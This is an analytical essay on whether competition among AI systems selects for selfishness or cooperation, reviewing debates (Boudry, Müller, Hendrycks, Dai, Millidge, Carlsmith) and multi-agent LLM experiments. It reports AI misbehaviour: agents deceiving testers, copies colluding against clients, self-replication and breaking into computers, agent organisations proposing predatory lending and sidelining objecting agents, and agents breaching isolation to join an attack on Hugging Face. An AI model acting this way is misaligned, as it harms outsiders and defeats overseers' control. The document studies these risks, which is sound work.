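In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue against Hendrycks by comparing AI systems to dogs. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and that breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by choosing which ones reproduce. A dog that bites people leaves few puppies, because its owner kills it or keeps it from breeding.

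In their view, Hendrycks's argument depends on two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, while the narrow one covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which traits to favour. Only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they have reason to get rid of systems that seem selfish or deceitful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI systems that design their own successors. The systems determine how their descendants differ from them, but people decide, at least at first, which descendants get computing power.

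Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not favour selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. A government that breeds AI weapons may control their reproduction completely, as breeders of fighting dogs do.

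This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI systems, but we can infer less from it about how those systems will treat outsiders. The people who choose an airline are mostly the people its mistakes would kill, because they fly on it, whereas someone who buys a bargaining agent or a weapon is usually not the person it might harm. Guard dogs obey their owners and threaten everyone else because breeders wanted both traits. Selection by breeders or buyers favours good conduct toward the people doing the selecting, which resembles an internal norm. It favours restraint toward outsiders only if the law, public anger or the buyer's own conscience makes harming them unattractive.

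In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. They think the comparison with breeding is too comforting because no single breeder is in charge. A developer may select for docility, but the platforms that use its systems may prefer ones that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may prefer ones that are good at attacking.

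In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Dogs became more varied because thousands of people bred them for different purposes. He thinks differences among buyers likewise make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. But nearly all dogs tolerate people, however much they vary in size and coat, because nearly all breeders wanted that. AI systems should similarly come to share whatever traits most buyers want. If most buyers want agents that win for them and ask few questions, variety in other traits won't protect the people those agents defeat.

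Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders select animals for superficial traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which do not make them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people control other animals largely because people are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess is a weak comparison, though, because a chess program deals only with a board. A system that gets better at persuading customers or finding flaws in software may also get better at persuading its supervisors or getting around their safeguards, even if it has no desire for power.

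### What buyers cannot see

Buyers can select only on what they can observe. Suppose one AI assistant completes 90 of every 100 tasks and reports all 10 failures. Another completes 85 but reports only 5 of its 15 failures. A buyer who sees only the reports will choose the less honest and less useful assistant. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread.

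Airlines are a poor guide here because crashes become public knowledge. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are unusually opaque, but point out that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing anything about genes. Breeders don't need to know how a trait arises, but they do need to know whether an animal has it, and those farmers could see, for example, whether a dog bit children.

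In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond to Boudry's commentary on their paper. They argue that developers will be able to test complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people give copies of that agent ten million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about a hundred times a day.

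Some AI systems might also deceive their testers. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive in each generation without prompting their developers to select against these traits. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of how selfishness arises, but harmful traits can also spread without deception.

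Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled this possibility. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants.

When test scores were uncorrelated with true value, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from a quarter at the start to about 35% at the end, whereas there were none when scores matched true value perfectly. At a correlation of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could still become permanent, though the outcome varied between runs. Stricter selection made the populations settle sooner but hardly changed how many of their beliefs were deceptive. A developer who relies on a flawed test therefore gains little by applying it more strictly.

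In another of Eicher's results, 32% of the surviving beliefs were deceptive when a tenth of the available beliefs came from a group designed to score well and do harm. The increase is smaller than it looks, because the 32% includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other groups, which the tenth leaves out. Eicher also chose the correlations instead of measuring them in real tests, so the simulation cannot show how bad present tests are.

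Boudry says that developers invariably respond to deception by retraining their models, and that models have done better on tests of good behaviour as a result. Domestication should work this way when developers notice the problem. But scores would also improve if selection favoured systems that do well on the tests, so better scores are not enough to show that the systems behave well elsewhere.

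### Systems that escape their breeders

All these writers agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral." Boudry describes an early example, Tierra, a closed digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve there, and then other parasites evolve that live off them.

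Tierra is a warning about uncontrolled evolution. Because its programs exploit other programs, it also counts against the expectation that AI systems left to evolve would be kind to one another.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which creates new versions of coding agents, tests them and keeps promising ones as parents of further versions. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into computers and copied themselves there. They say these abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible, even though evolution did not produce them.

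Boudry thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to control such systems to the overuse of antibiotics, since any attempt that doesn't fully succeed leaves the most resistant systems to multiply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators need a way to measure when a system's ability to evolve is great enough that they should step in.

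### Three kinds of group

A group of AI systems might be a set of copies of one model, a team of different models, or all the systems that serve one company or state. In the simplest model of group selection, cooperation spreads among AI systems under the same condition as among humans, F_ST × b > c, where c is what a cooperator gives up and b is the benefit to its group. Suppose half of all AI systems are copies of a model that cooperates with its team, and the other half are copies of one that does not.

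| How the groups are made up | F_ST | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Each group contains copies of only one model | 1 | 1 |
| Each group has 95 copies of one model and 5 of the other | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Teams of 4, picked at random | 0.25 | 4 |
| Teams of 20, picked at random | 0.05 | 20 |

Copies of a single model are therefore far better candidates for group selection than any human group described so far, including the Kenyan herding peoples, whose norms had an F_ST of at most about 0.2. Teams that mix different models may be no better candidates than human groups. If every company hires its agents from the same few suppliers, the teams will be much alike, and an agent that leaves the work to its teammates may look efficient and get hired more often.

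A company or state may use the same AI systems as its rival. If two states at war ran the same model, the outcome could not favour that model's traits over another model's. It could still favour one side's instructions, or its rules for supervising the systems.

### Why copies gain nothing by free riding

In the four-player public goods game, four cooperative copies of one model each end with 32 units, for a total of 128. If one copy misreads its instructions and contributes nothing, it ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Among people, the free rider would leave more descendants, and some of them would free ride too. But if the company spends each copy's earnings on running more copies, the free rider's 44 units buy more copies of the same model, and those copies cooperate as before. The team's total also falls to 116 units, so the mistake leaves the model with fewer new copies than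 full cooperation would have.

When a group consists of copies of one model, the within-group selection term in the Price equation is zero because the copies have no inherited differences. A tendency to free ride whenever possible would be in every copy, and would put the whole model at a disadvantage against models without it.

Real copies differ more than this because they can keep notes on their work. If a company gives every agent the notes of the agent that earned the most, free riding could spread among copies with identical files.

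Copies gain no evolutionary advantage from free riding, but training can still teach them to do it. A copy that contributes all 20 of its units gets back only 8 from its own contribution. If the developer rewards each copy for its own earnings, training will reinforce withholding in the file they share, until they all withhold. If the developer rewards the team's total, training will reinforce contributing, since each unit contributed adds 1.6 units to the pot.

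### Copies that work for different people

Copies can also conflict because they serve different principals (the people or organisations they act for). Suppose a buyer and a seller of a house each use a copy of the same model to negotiate the price. Both copies have the same disposition to get the best deal for their client, so one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. We can use F_ST to assess whether a disposition can spread through competition between groups, but not to predict what two copies will try to achieve in a particular conversation.

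Buyers have good reason to prefer models whose copies don't favour each other when negotiating for opposing clients. But if buyers could not detect such favouritism, it might spread. For instance, two copies could settle on terms that require both clients to keep paying for more work by the same model. Hendrycks's worry about nepotism is more convincing for copies of one model than for AI systems in general, because the copies are related in the sense that kin selection requires. Nepotism could make them more cooperative with one another but less faithful to their clients.

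### Few developers and frequent retraining

Selection between groups of copies may still be weak if only a few companies develop the leading models. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperation could not gain an advantage with only two groups, however large its benefit. That result does not carry over directly, because they asked whether one cooperator's descendants could take over a population, whereas a developer can make every copy cooperative from the start. But chance still matters more when there are few competitors. If one of three developers wins because it bought chips before a shortage, its models' traits will become common regardless of how well the copies worked together.

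Developers also copy one another's methods quickly, especially when they publish their models. Boudry and Friederich note that this mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Copying could help or hinder cooperation. If one company finds a training method that makes agents work well together, its rivals may adopt it within months, before the company has displaced any of them. Cooperation has then spread by imitation, as in Richerson's model of neighbouring villages, but the companies have become more alike, which leaves fewer differences for competition to select among. Rivals may also copy only what raises sales and miss what made the agents trustworthy.

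Retraining has no close human parallel. A tribe that has kept its promises for centuries is unlikely to stop overnight, but a developer can change a trait in every copy of a model with one update. Suppose cooperative agents rise from 50% to 70% of all agents over a year because customers prefer them. If their developer then retrains them to bargain ruthlessly, the share of cooperative agents drops to zero once every copy is updated. Retraining could just as easily spread a good trait that competition had never favoured.

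If developers retrain their models every few months and customers take years to learn which models to trust, AI traits will often fail George Williams's test because they change too fast for selection to act on them. Competition would still influence the result, because developers train for what they expect to sell. But a developer who believes that ruthless agents win can make every copy ruthless before any ruthless agent has outcompeted the others.

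## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

Researchers can test parts of the argument by putting many AI agents into a simulated society and watching which behaviour spreads. Most such experiments use language models. They are quick to run and easy to repeat, unlike a study of New Guinean clans, but very few let groups compete.

### Assistants for users who copy high earners

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each let an AI assistant play games for them. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for the assistants when asked for a collective strategy (an altruistic or prosocial one, for example) and hundreds more when asked for a selfish one. Each model then turned its strategies into short programs, so the researchers could run large games without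 calling the model at every move.

The three games each last 20 rounds, and in each round players either cooperate or defect. The first is a public goods game that doubles contributions. In the second, a collective-risk game, everyone gets a bonus in any round when at least half the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a shared stock that regrows if they hold back. Players are anonymous, cannot communicate, and see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

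In each generation, every user plays four games with random partners and then compares earnings with one random user. The more that person earned by comparison, the likelier the user is to adopt the same model and the same kind of instruction. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
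|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total earnings possible to 100% for the highest.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective users remained common in two of the games with groups of four. If half of all users give the collective instruction, 1 in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, compared with about 1 in 18 billion billion groups of 64. Members of all-collective groups attract imitators when those groups earn far more than others, even if collective users earn less than selfish ones in mixed groups.

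This is group selection only in a very weak sense. Each group dissolves after one game. It never grows, splits or displaces another group, and nobody copies it as a group. When groups form at random, F_ST × b is the part of the benefit that returns to the contributor. In the public goods game, the contributor gets back 0.5 units for each unit given in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. Both are less than the unit given, so players who contribute regardless of what others do should become less common, though more slowly in small groups.

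Reciprocity may sustain cooperation better in the small groups than in the large ones. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. In a group of four, one player's move is a third of what each partner sees, so cooperating can keep the partners cooperating, whereas in a group of 64 it makes almost no difference. A selfish player in a small group could therefore gain from cooperating, even without selection between groups.

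Another result counts against the group selection explanation. Willis and colleagues note that multilevel selection acts on the luck of landing in a good group, which averages out if each user plays more games. Yet when they raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, the collective shares in groups of four barely changed, to 40%, 19% and 54%.

If earnings did not affect whom people copied, there would be no selection, and collective users would average about half the population. The figures of 40% and 18% therefore suggest that selection worked against collective users even in groups of four. Collective users exceeded half only in the shared-stock game. In that game, 84% of users had ended up with Gemini, whose selfish strategies also preserved the stock in small groups. When Willis and colleagues made selection stronger, collective users generally became rarer.

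Small groups do not protect cooperation if there are no other groups to compare them with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied language models in another collective-risk game. When a single group made up the whole population, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because a player that gives less than its partners always earns more than they do. Under this selection, groups reached their target less often than when the experimenters picked models at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk, though not when selection was weak.

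Willis and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about norm-bound groups, because the players had no way to identify, punish or exclude a defector. It is better evidence for the paper's warning that large numbers of anonymous assistants may ruin a shared resource if users simply copy high earners.

### Agents that vote on their own rules

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave their agents more features of human groups in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. The agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish, and must eat a fixed amount each round. They can punish one another at their own expense, and they learn how others have fared. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in ordinary language and the group votes on which one to adopt. The agents must learn from experience how their actions affect their earnings.

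Altruistic populations lasted longer in harsh environments, while selfish populations did better in rich ones. This is likely because greedy agents soon empty a poor lake, whereas modest agents in a rich lake leave fish they could safely have eaten. The language models also differed in how well they sustained cooperation. In a simpler version that used programmed agents instead, cooperation faded once the researchers switched punishment off.

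These results support a qualified form of the third premise, that groups with cooperative norms do better. Norms affected how long a population lasted, but which norms helped depended on the surroundings, much as strict norms seem to suit some nations better than others. However, each population had its own lake. If an altruistic population had shared a lake with a selfish one, the selfish agents could have eaten the fish that the altruists left to breed.

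### One cooperative agent among five

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperation as restraint toward outsiders, which few experiments of this kind measure. Two teams of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, teammates argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team or betray it. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both betray, each loses 3. If only one betrays, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in one round, by five in another and by ten in a third.

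Hsing and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation written by a more cooperative model. Teams of five untrained copies cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained agent raised the figure to 62.2%, and adding more trained agents raised it to as much as 95.6%. A single agent trained this way also made teams of other companies' models more cooperative.

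The trained agent's arguments mattered more than its vote. When the experimenters let it state its choice but not argue for it, its team cooperated in only 38% of rounds. The agents also kept no memory of earlier discussions, so the trained agent had to persuade its teammates again each round. This process is weaker than teaching a norm that members then pass on. It also doesn't depend on the norm being good, since an agent trained to argue for betrayal might be just as persuasive.

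The experiment shows that a minority can change how a group treats outsiders, but it does not show that the change helps the group compete. In an ordinary round, cooperating lowers a team's own score by 3 and raises the other team's by 9, whatever the other team does. If one team always cooperates and the other always betrays, the first loses 150 points over a whole game and the second gains 150. Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples in which the agent favoured cooperation however the opponent behaved, and left out retaliatory reasoning.

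Hsing and colleagues measured the two teams' combined score, which cooperation always improves. They did not run a competition in which high-scoring teams replaced low-scoring ones. In such a competition, unconditionally cooperative teams would spread only if they were more than 33 percentage points more likely than ruthless teams to meet a cooperative team.

They also put the trained model into a simulated world where agents must trade two kinds of food to survive. Every agent, trained or not, was told to exploit others. In a population of 100 trained agents, 91.5% of encounters ended in a trade, and 85% of the agents died of old age instead of starving. The figures for 100 untrained agents were 21.6% and 13%. This looks like strong evidence that cooperative populations do better, at least when their members need one another's goods. However, this part of the study does not show one agent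 changing the rest, because every agent in the successful population was trained. The two populations also never met.

### Organisations that work better and behave worse

Anthropic's researchers reported a less encouraging result in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They compared a single AI model with an organisation of agents that all ran on that model, where each agent had a role and could communicate with the others. "Aligned" here means following the rules of conduct that the developer published and trained the model to follow.

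In ten of the 12 tasks, the organisation acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. Another AI model scored each proposal for business value and ethics. In the other two tasks, the organisation wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the researchers scored it on how many views it attracted and how much misinformation it recommended. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the researchers scored it on cost and missed cases.

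The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers repeated them with Opus 4.5. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single model's, where all scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
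| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Shen and colleagues describe one consultancy client, a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single model refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation of agents proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods, offering them long loans that refinanced automatically, and avoiding attention from regulators.

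Single models refused tasks more often, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical, but the difference in refusals explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' work less ethical, giving it an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single model's work.

The organisations behaved worse partly because they divided the work. An agent asked only for a financial projection did not consider whether the whole plan was harmful. Agents that reviewed one another's code often approved it without checking whether it could cause harm. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Human communities exclude people with bad reputations in a similar way, but here the exclusion protected a harmful plan.

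All the agents in an organisation ran on the same model, so inherited differences in values could not explain the misconduct. A team of copies could behave badly even when a single copy behaved well. But the gap between teams and single copies nearly closed with Opus 4.5 in two of the three kinds of task, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. They also chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so the results do not show that effective organisations behave worse in general.

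The business scores suggest that competition might favour worse-behaved organisations. In the consultancy tasks, Opus 4.5 organisations behaved much better than Opus 4.1 organisations but scored far lower on business value. A client who looked only at the business scores would therefore hire an Opus 4.1 organisation. Its agents' willingness to work together would not protect the people it harmed, who would mostly be outsiders, such as the bank's poorer customers.

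*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a real case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

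### The closest thing to a contest between groups

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) came closer than the other studies to testing competition between groups of language models. Six agents played repeated games in pairs, choosing each round whether to cooperate. In the first version, each agent tried to maximize its own score. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the third, they played against both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often they cooperated.

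| Model | No teams | Teams, playing rivals only | Teams, playing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In two of the three models, cooperation was highest when agents had both teammates and rivals, mostly because they cooperated with teammates. The third model, Cogito, did not follow this pattern and understood the game least well. Tonini and Galke take the results as evidence that rivalry between groups can make AI agents more cooperative, as some theorists think it did for people.

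The instructions could explain the results just as well. Agents in the third version were told to seek the highest score for their group as well as for themselves. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one betrays the other, and 2 if both betray, so an agent that cooperates with a teammate is following its instructions. Agents also cooperated more with partners they could not yet identify, which the instructions could explain too, because two of each agent's five possible partners were teammates. Tonini and Galke did not compare the teams' scores, and no team's behaviour spread to another. Competitive pressure also does not always help. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites an experiment in which the threat of elimination made debating agents more competitive and worse at their task.

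Other studies select among groups, but the groups don't compete directly. Kumar, Saito and Niranjani (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved sets of rules for whole societies of agents by favouring those that scored well for productivity, survival and lack of conflict. Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored only 0.249 out of 1, and rules that an AI model wrote with knowledge of the scoring system scored 0.332. The researchers report that cooperative rules evolved without any instruction to cooperate, but they had chosen a score that favoured peaceful, productive societies. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) also selects groups by a score that its designers chose, and its agents are much simpler than language models.

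Groups can also compete for members. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models choose each round between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, as students did in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. This tests whether agents prefer enforcement, but the experimenters supply both institutions, and the two do not compete for survival. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models competition between groups, but it studies the spread of people's ways of using AI rather than the conduct of AI agents.

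### What a direct test would need

No published experiment with language models seems to have let lasting groups with different norms compete and then spread the winners' norms to other groups. Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could have 40 teams of five agents write and enforce their own rules while competing for computing time. After each contest, the losing team would receive a copy of the winner's rules. With 40 teams, a single lucky win would matter less, and the researchers could measure F_ST throughout.

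It is harder to show that competition between groups caused any change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised their replacements. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection might have caused these changes, but each model might also tend to make strategies more or less cooperative whenever it rewrites them. The paper therefore adds a neutral condition, in which success does not affect which agents survive.

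A test of group competition would need the same safeguard, a second population of teams in which a coin toss decides whose rules get copied. In a third population, teams would see how they ranked but keep their own rules. People contribute more just from seeing such a ranking, and language models might too. In a fourth, the researchers would shuffle agents and rules among the teams after every contest, which would remove most lasting differences between groups. If cooperation rose much more in the main population than in the other three, competition between groups would be the best explanation.

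The researchers would also have to record separately how agents treat teammates, rivals and bystanders who cannot retaliate. A single cooperation rate could rise because teams had become fairer to everyone, or because they had become better at working together against everyone else. Some contests would have to give teams a chance to win by harming bystanders, to test whether restraint survives competition.

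## Whether competition would favour coalitions of AI systems with good values

Until somebody runs such a test, anyone who expects good values to win among AI systems has to rely on argument. The argument for that view is adapted from the case that norm-bound human groups outcompete unconstrained ones.

1. AI systems that share values can cooperate at lower cost than systems that don't.
2. Groups that cooperate at lower cost outcompete other groups.
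3. The values that successful groups share would include care for people.
4. Rivals without such care could not cooperate as well.

The first two premises are about systems that share values with one another, and the last two are about systems whose values are good for people. People call both kinds of system "aligned", which makes the argument seem stronger than it is, because systems can share values that are bad for people.

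### Trading and merging

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared AI systems with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, but they must then bargain, enforce contracts and miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff from pursuing their own ends. Dai suggested that merging might suit two AI systems much better, because they could create a third system to pursue a combination of their goals.

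Suppose one AI system has 60 units of resources and wants to build hospitals, while another has 40 and wants to build railways. If they fight, the war destroys 30 units and the winner takes the remaining 70. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, so on average 42 units go to hospitals and 28 to railways. Both do better if they hand everything to a new system that wants to spend 60 units on hospitals and 40 on railways. A treaty could promise the same division, but either side might break it later, whereas the new system would keep to the division because it wants both projects in those proportions.

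Merging works only if each side can check the new system's goals before giving anything up. Nobody can yet do this reliably with language models, because any goals they have are spread across the same parameters as everything else they have learned. Systems whose goals others could inspect might therefore have an advantage, but nobody has shown how to build highly capable ones.

Dai describes a simpler route in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people can. Large companies have an advantage in many industries, but people in a company have conflicting aims, and the resulting problems grow faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs that could come into conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. A company stops growing when these problems outweigh the advantages of size. If every worker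 were a copy of one AI system devoted to the chief executive, most of these problems would disappear. Dai thinks some countries might put their whole economies under one such system and outcompete countries that refuse to.

He is probably right that shared values remove conflicts of interest, but groups have other difficulties. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, agents running on the same model divided up the work and lost sight of whether the whole plan was harmful.

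### Shared goals, good and bad

Dai's reasoning doesn't require the shared goal to be good, because any goal can make cooperation easier if every member of the group holds it. For example, he says the single system that runs a country's economy might serve a supreme leader.

The members must want the same outcome, though, not just have similar goals. Two AI systems that each want to make as much money as possible for their own company have similar goals, but they are rivals. If one gave away its inventions, the other would profit at its expense. But if both want fewer children to die of malaria, either can give the other money without setting back its own goal.

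The hopeful argument is therefore somewhat persuasive when the rivals are selfish, because they have to bargain with each other over everything. It is much weaker when the rivals share an aim that is bad for people, such as making one ruler as powerful as possible or covering the land with factories.

### How far cheap cooperation would carry a group

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk that empires stop growing mainly because rulers cannot control their subordinates. A pharaoh who wants more land has to send a general, who may decide to seize the throne, and then appoint officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge compares the possible result to the evolution of animals from single cells, which produced living things many times larger than any bacterium.

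Millidge expects something like cancer in very large groups of AI systems, where some members may start to multiply for their own sake. Distance would make this harder to prevent, because a copy sent to another star would have to act alone for years between messages, and its goals might change.

Success can also attract opposition. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which helps explain why no single kind of plankton has taken over the sea. Rivals might unite against a leading group of AI systems in the same way. As Millidge notes, a group that is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. Cooperating with little overhead is an advantage, but a group that does so can still lose to a rival with more chips or electricity.

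### Whether competition produces kindness

Millidge argues that harsh competition produced human values, in reply to the common fear that such competition among AI systems would strip away every value except the drive to grow. An animal with friends has help when it is in trouble, and anger makes it punish those who cheat it. Human societies developed such drives into ideas like duty, honour and justice, which parents could teach and which let larger groups work together. Millidge thinks liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because their members could cooperate despite disagreeing about a great deal.

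He thinks a society of many AI systems might develop similar values, especially since language models have already learned about them from human writing. But he sets conditions for this and doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

| Condition | How it favours cooperative values | Whether AI systems would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Nobody can afford to ignore everybody else | One system may become far stronger than the rest |
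| Dealings that benefit both sides | Trade is worth more than fighting | Systems that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
| Memory and reputation | Those who cheat lose future partners | Probably, and better than people do |
| Limits on computation | Simple rules save the work of judging every case | A powerful system may be able to judge every case |

The limit on computation may matter most for people. Someone who believes stealing is wrong will leave an unlocked bicycle alone even in an empty street. A system that can work out that nobody will ever discover the theft has no practical need for the rule. Millidge thinks such systems might still cooperate nearly all the time, but they would do so because they had calculated that it was in their interest.

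Better monitoring could have a similar effect. If AI systems could read one another's thoughts, cheating might become impossible. They would then cooperate very well without needing values that exist to discourage cheating.

The history of human competition is also less encouraging than Millidge's account suggests. The Turkana are loyal to one another and raid their neighbours. Competition doesn't always favour the winners' own welfare either. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

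### Cooperation that leaves people out

Even if AI systems became kind to one another, they might not be kind to people. Hendrycks expects them to stop cooperating with people who have nothing to offer in return, and points out that people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Millidge's own conditions support this objection, because they include roughly equal power, which people would not have with far more capable systems. Millidge suggests that people might keep their place by connecting their brains directly to AI systems, but nobody can yet do this in the way he has in mind.

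The law might not protect people either. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that it will, and compares people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. The pensioners mostly need the locals to respect their property, and they are safest if the locals rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai answers that AI systems that can merge will not need laws for this.

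This reply is strong only if merging becomes easy. As long as AI systems make contracts with one another, they will have some use for courts. A system that robbed people could then make its trading partners worry that it would rob them next.

Another hope is that highly intelligent systems would work out that they should care for people. Hendrycks answers that this depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that people would benefit if AI systems acted on those truths, and that AI systems that know the truths will obey them. All three are uncertain. For example, a system that tried to maximise pleasure in the world might replace people with machines that needed less space and energy. A language model may also explain kindness well without being disposed to act kindly.

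We should therefore not expect competition alone to make AI systems care about people. They are more likely to share this value if developers instil and maintain it, or if the systems still need something from people.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The claim that uncaring rivals could not cooperate as well faces an objection from game theory called the strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow the same strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts the player who made it, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

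Paul Christiano brought the idea into the discussion of AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), as the assumption that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, by imagining a utilitarian who wants to create as much happiness as possible competing with an AI system that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. Both need resources and protection, so they can follow the same plan until the end, when one uses what it has gathered for happiness and the other for paper clips.

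If the assumption is true, two coalitions that start with equal resources and compete equally well can each expect to end up with about half, whatever their values. Each can also copy behaviour that helps the other. If trustworthy systems attract more partners, the paper-clip maker can keep its promises for as long as this gets it more paper clips. A coalition with good values therefore needs some advantage that its rivals cannot copy if it is to end up with more than they do.

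### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false, and most of his reasons suggest that good values would be a disadvantage. A system with good values may refuse to lie or steal even when a rival is willing to. It may have to protect people, who are fragile. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, and a rival that gave this no thought would have an advantage over a system that stopped to consider it. These disadvantages would remain even if engineers could give an AI system any values they liked.

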